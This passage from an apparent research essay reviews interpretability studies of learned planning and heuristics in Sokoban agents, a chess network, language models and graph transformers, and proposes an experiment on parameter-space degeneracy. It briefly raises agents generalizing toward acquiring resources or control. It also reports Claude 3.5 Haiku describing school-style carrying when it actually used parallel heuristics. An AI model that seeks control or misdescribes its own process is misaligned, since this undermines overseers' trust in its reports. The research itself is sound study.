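Elliott and colleagues suggest that the opposite could happen in agents trained in many environments. The best policy might recognize each environment and tailor its behavior to it. But acquiring resources or control is useful in many environments, and a network might represent this general behavior with fewer effective parameters than it would need for many tailored policies. Learning could then favor the general behavior even if it earned slightly less reward. They did not test this, and an empty grid with one piece of cheese has no resources to acquire.

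Since their estimator requires only a policy and a way to measure its regret, researchers could also use it on agents that plan. They could train Sokoban agents on fixed sets of ten to a million levels, then use new levels and probes to determine which agents plan and which have memorized solutions. If both kinds solved every level in the same training set, estimating λ on that set would compare them at equal regret. Repeating this with larger sets would show whether planning becomes the more degenerate solution and, if so, at how many levels.

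## What has been found inside trained networks

Some Sokoban agents plan, and researchers have worked out much of how they do it. Studies have found other networks that look ahead in chess, plan rhymes when writing verse, or use specialized rules for arithmetic. Some networks combine planning with rules, and the rules can override the planning even when it has found the right answer.

### A planner made of local rules

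The most detailed evidence concerns the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a Sokoban agent that runs the same three layers three times before each move. It learns from rewards, without a built-in planning algorithm or a model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent and used probes to read its internal values. A probe could usually predict from the values at a single square whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Together, these predictions usually formed routes from the boxes to the targets.

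The Sokoban agent built its routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. If the obvious route was blocked, the agent could replace it with a longer one before moving. Holding the agent still for five steps improved its routes further. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had found that a DRC agent often pauses for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changes faster during those pauses.

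Alternatively, the agent may use complicated heuristics that only look like planning. To test whether the routes affect its behavior, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short path and a long one. They changed the agent's internal values to mark the short path as unused and to point the agent toward the long one. The agent took the long path in 90% to 99% of the levels, depending on the layer they changed, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Redirecting a box instead of the agent worked in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

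In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the plan to particular weights. A DRC agent has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, the numbers represent parts of a path, such as the squares from which a box will move right. When the researchers erased the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3%.

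The network builds paths with small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If a box will move right from one square, these weights also mark the next square "right". Weaker weights allow the path to turn. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps so that another path can form. When two directions are marked on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

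Each of these steps is a simple local rule, and they amount to a search only because the network repeats them across the board and over time. The compactness argument relies on this kind of reuse, since the network stores its path-extending rule once and applies it everywhere. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4.

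The search takes a goal as input in a limited sense. Targets are in different places in each level, and the agent can plan toward any of them. But the weights that start a path respond to how a target looks in the game, so the agent has no obvious way to accept a different kind of goal, such as keeping the boxes apart. Bush and colleagues gave it new routes to its usual goal and saw it form plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

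Taufeeque and colleagues call their agent a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the term requires the system to represent an objective internally. The numbers in the agent's path channels work somewhat like estimates of how good a move is, but they leave out the small per-step penalty that was part of the training reward. The agent prefers short paths because those usually connect a box to a target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. Part of its objective is therefore in the timing of the search, so no one could overwrite that part the way they could overwrite a goal stored in a dedicated slot.

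### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, processes each position once, and reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

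They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they ran the network on the real position and on a slightly altered one, then copied the internal values for a single square from the second run into the first. The effect was far larger for the square where the player's second move would land than for most other squares. Replacing that square's values in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the right first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.

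The network also has an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the single number that controls this connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

Simple heuristics that respond only to the current position can't easily explain the later move's effect. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, and they followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines. This is closer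 to search, although the behavior varies a lot between positions.

The mechanism is closely tied to chess. Many attention heads follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook, and the network's input already includes which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. Jenner and colleagues didn't try giving the network a different goal, such as losing as quickly as possible. A network might be able to look many moves ahead in chess without having any mechanism it could use to plan a journey.

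In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that look-ahead doesn't always determine a chess network's move. They worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move if stopped at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move, even when the winning move was an immediate checkmate.

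They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests by Jenner and colleagues. The network still represented the later moves, and they still affected its output, so the look-ahead was working. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead of the winning one. It seemed to have learned a preference for safe play that overrode its look-ahead.

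Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at one of the last layers recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed 129 it had previously solved. The change affects how cautiously the network plays but doesn't give it a new goal. Sandmann and colleagues don't have a detailed account of how the network implements the preference for safety.

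In the full engine, the network's learned preferences act as heuristics that guide a tree search written by people. With enough search, the engine finds the forgotten moves, but it would need less search if it used the preferences from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer helps. A rule like "play safe" can therefore improve performance overall and still override look-ahead in unusual positions.

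### Planned words in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that when Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming poem, it sometimes picks the rhyming word before it starts the line, instead of waiting until the end to pick a word that fits.

In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the second with "rabbit". To see how the model produced this rhyme, the researchers approximated parts of it with a more readable network whose units, called features, often correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which introduces the comparison at the end.

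When Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. The words before it usually changed to suit the new ending. This is quite close to overwriting a goal slot, but the goal is a single word, and the experiment used only two words. The experiment also doesn't show that the model compares many possible lines. The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

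Two studies from 2026 tested open models and found less planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from the internal values at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But when they replaced those values with ones from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched rhymes, in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. The other models, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, were almost unaffected and relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the results for the other models show that a network can hold information about a future word without using it to plan.

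Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning, under which the planned word must also influence the words before it. For example, a model that will complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first output "an". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest produced "an" reliably. Turning off its features for the planned word made "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, large models often identified a rhyme early, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

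Models that write out their reasoning appear to plan more openly, but what they write may not match what they compute. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play tic-tac-toe. In one example, the model, playing O, wrote a plan to force a win, misdescribed the board, and chose a move that counts as optimal. Only two squares were empty and X could win on either, so O would lose whichever it picked, and the optimal move is no evidence of planning. In another example, the model wrote that only one square was empty when six were, and again chose an optimal move. The paper interprets this as the use of patterns in the prompt instead of an internal search.

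### Rules for arithmetic, orbits and graphs

Addition has a well-known general method, but Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to use it when it answers in one step. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates that the sum is near 92 while another computes the last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

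*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) also concludes that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For instance, one neuron responds to results that match the digit pattern 005 and to results between 4 and 6. Sandmann and colleagues contrast this finding with their own, in which a network computes the solution with an algorithm but then overrides it. Both arithmetic studies examined models from 2024 or earlier, and a model that writes out its working could use a different method.

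These rules can take fewer parameters than they seem to. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, but only 55 combinations of last digits if the order doesn't matter, so a model can get the last digit of every answer from 55 rules. Lindsey and colleagues also found that the rule for 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, where the model had to predict a time or a year ending in 5. Rules that serve several tasks would reduce the advantage of a general procedure in the break-even count.

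A network can also make accurate predictions without learning the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests for this by giving a trained model a small amount of new data and checking how it extrapolates. Models trained on planetary orbits predicted orbits well, but their extrapolations didn't follow the forces that Newton's law predicts, as they should have if the models had learned Newtonian mechanics. In the board game Othello, the models' extrapolations depended on which moves were legal. A network that tracks only legal moves doesn't need to distinguish between two boards that allow the same ones. By Hebbar's argument about discarded information, ignoring the differences between such boards could free parameters, but the test doesn't measure volume.

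The evidence from graph problems is mixed. In 2024, *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reported that small transformers could learn to determine whether two points in a graph are connected, given the right training data. For each point, the network stored the set of points reachable from it, and each layer combined these sets into larger ones, so the number of points it could search grew exponentially with the number of layers. This is a general method, but the networks had more trouble learning it on larger graphs, and neither extra parameters nor written reasoning solved the problem.

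A year later, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, traced some of these failures to the training data. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve graphs in which no two connected points are more than 3^*L* steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers and 27 for three. The model learns the general method when trained mostly on graphs within this limit, but learns a heuristic based on how many links each point has when most of the graphs exceed it. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the limit from the training data, standard transformers also learned the general method.

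Good performance on graphs doesn't always require search, however. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found nearly perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains. The suggested explanation is that a network can assign each point in a grid a position in a low-dimensional space and infer from the positions whether a path exists, without following the path.

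### What these findings can't explain

These findings show what training produced in particular networks, but not why. Several causes could lead to the same mechanism, and they are hard to separate once training is over.

Lower loss is one possible reason a network learns search or heuristics. Leela's network learned to predict which moves a tree search would explore most, so looking ahead directly lowers its loss. It could have learned look-ahead for this reason even if look-ahead took up less of parameter space than heuristics. The graph experiments are another example, because the general method can't solve graphs beyond the network's limit, so a heuristic can reduce the loss further.

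Architecture is another possible cause. The DRC agent applies the same weights at every square and runs its layers repeatedly, which suits a procedure that extends paths one step at a time. But architecture can't be the whole explanation, because Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent that uses a residual network without the DRC's recurrent layers.

The order of learning could matter too. Bush and colleagues examined their agent at intervals over the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps. As its internal plans became easier to read, it also benefited more from extra time to think. This suggests that the plans and the planning-like behavior developed together, but the agent might have learned planning first either because it was easy to reach in training or because it occupied more volume in parameter space.

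Degeneracy is a plausible explanation for the Sokoban planner, since a few shared rules for extending paths could take far fewer parameters than separate rules for many levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starts. Finding it in all five networks suggests that planning isn't a rare accident in this setup, but with so few networks, the true share that learn it could be as low as 55% (at 95% confidence). We would also expect a consistent result from any of the other causes.

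Researchers have mostly looked for planning in games and poems, where it would be useful, and in chess they filtered out the easier puzzles. These studies show that training can produce planning, but because the cases were selected this way, we can't use them to estimate what share of networks would learn it on a typical task.

### A comparison that would isolate degeneracy

To separate degeneracy from the other causes, researchers would need two solutions with the same loss in the same architecture, one that plans and one that uses specialized rules. Sokoban would be a suitable task because they already know what a planner looks like in a network trained on it. They could train a DRC agent on a fixed set of levels until it solved all of them by planning.

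Researchers might have to force a second agent to learn rules. Giving it an extra reward for failing on additional levels, much as Huang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers on extra images, could produce an agent that solves the training levels but fails on new ones. However, that agent might still have a planner and switch it off in unfamiliar levels. Researchers would have to rule this out by intervening on the agent's internal values, as Bush and colleagues did, before removing the extra reward and training both agents to the same loss.

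The losses would have to match very closely, because over enough examples even a tiny difference in loss can cancel an advantage in degeneracy. It would be best to train both agents to give the same probabilities for every move in every training position, which would make both their losses and their behavior there identical.

| Other explanation | How to control for it |
|---|---|
| Lower loss | Match the move probabilities in every training position |
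| Architecture | Use the same layers, the same weight sharing and the same distribution of starting weights |
| Preference for small weights | Train without weight decay |
| Order of learning | Check that training can reach both solutions, and vary the order of the levels |

With these controls, researchers could estimate the volume around each solution at several tolerances, including any separate copies elsewhere in parameter space, and then train many new agents from random starts and count how many learn to plan. If planning solutions occupy more volume but most new agents learn rules, something other than degeneracy determines the outcome.

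The two results could agree in one setting by coincidence, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with different numbers of levels. Rules may have more volume than planning when there are few levels, but less when there are many. If degeneracy is the cause, new agents should switch from rules to planning at about the number of levels where planning starts to have more volume.

Adding levels could also cause a similar switch to planning by making rules harder to learn. The researchers could test this by giving each pass through the layers its own weights, which would increase the number of parameters needed for planning but not for rules that need only one pass. If volume determines what training finds, the switch should then require more levels, and the volume estimates should predict how many more. Separate weights also change how gradient descent behaves, so a later switch would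 be weak evidence for the volume explanation unless the number of extra levels matched the prediction.
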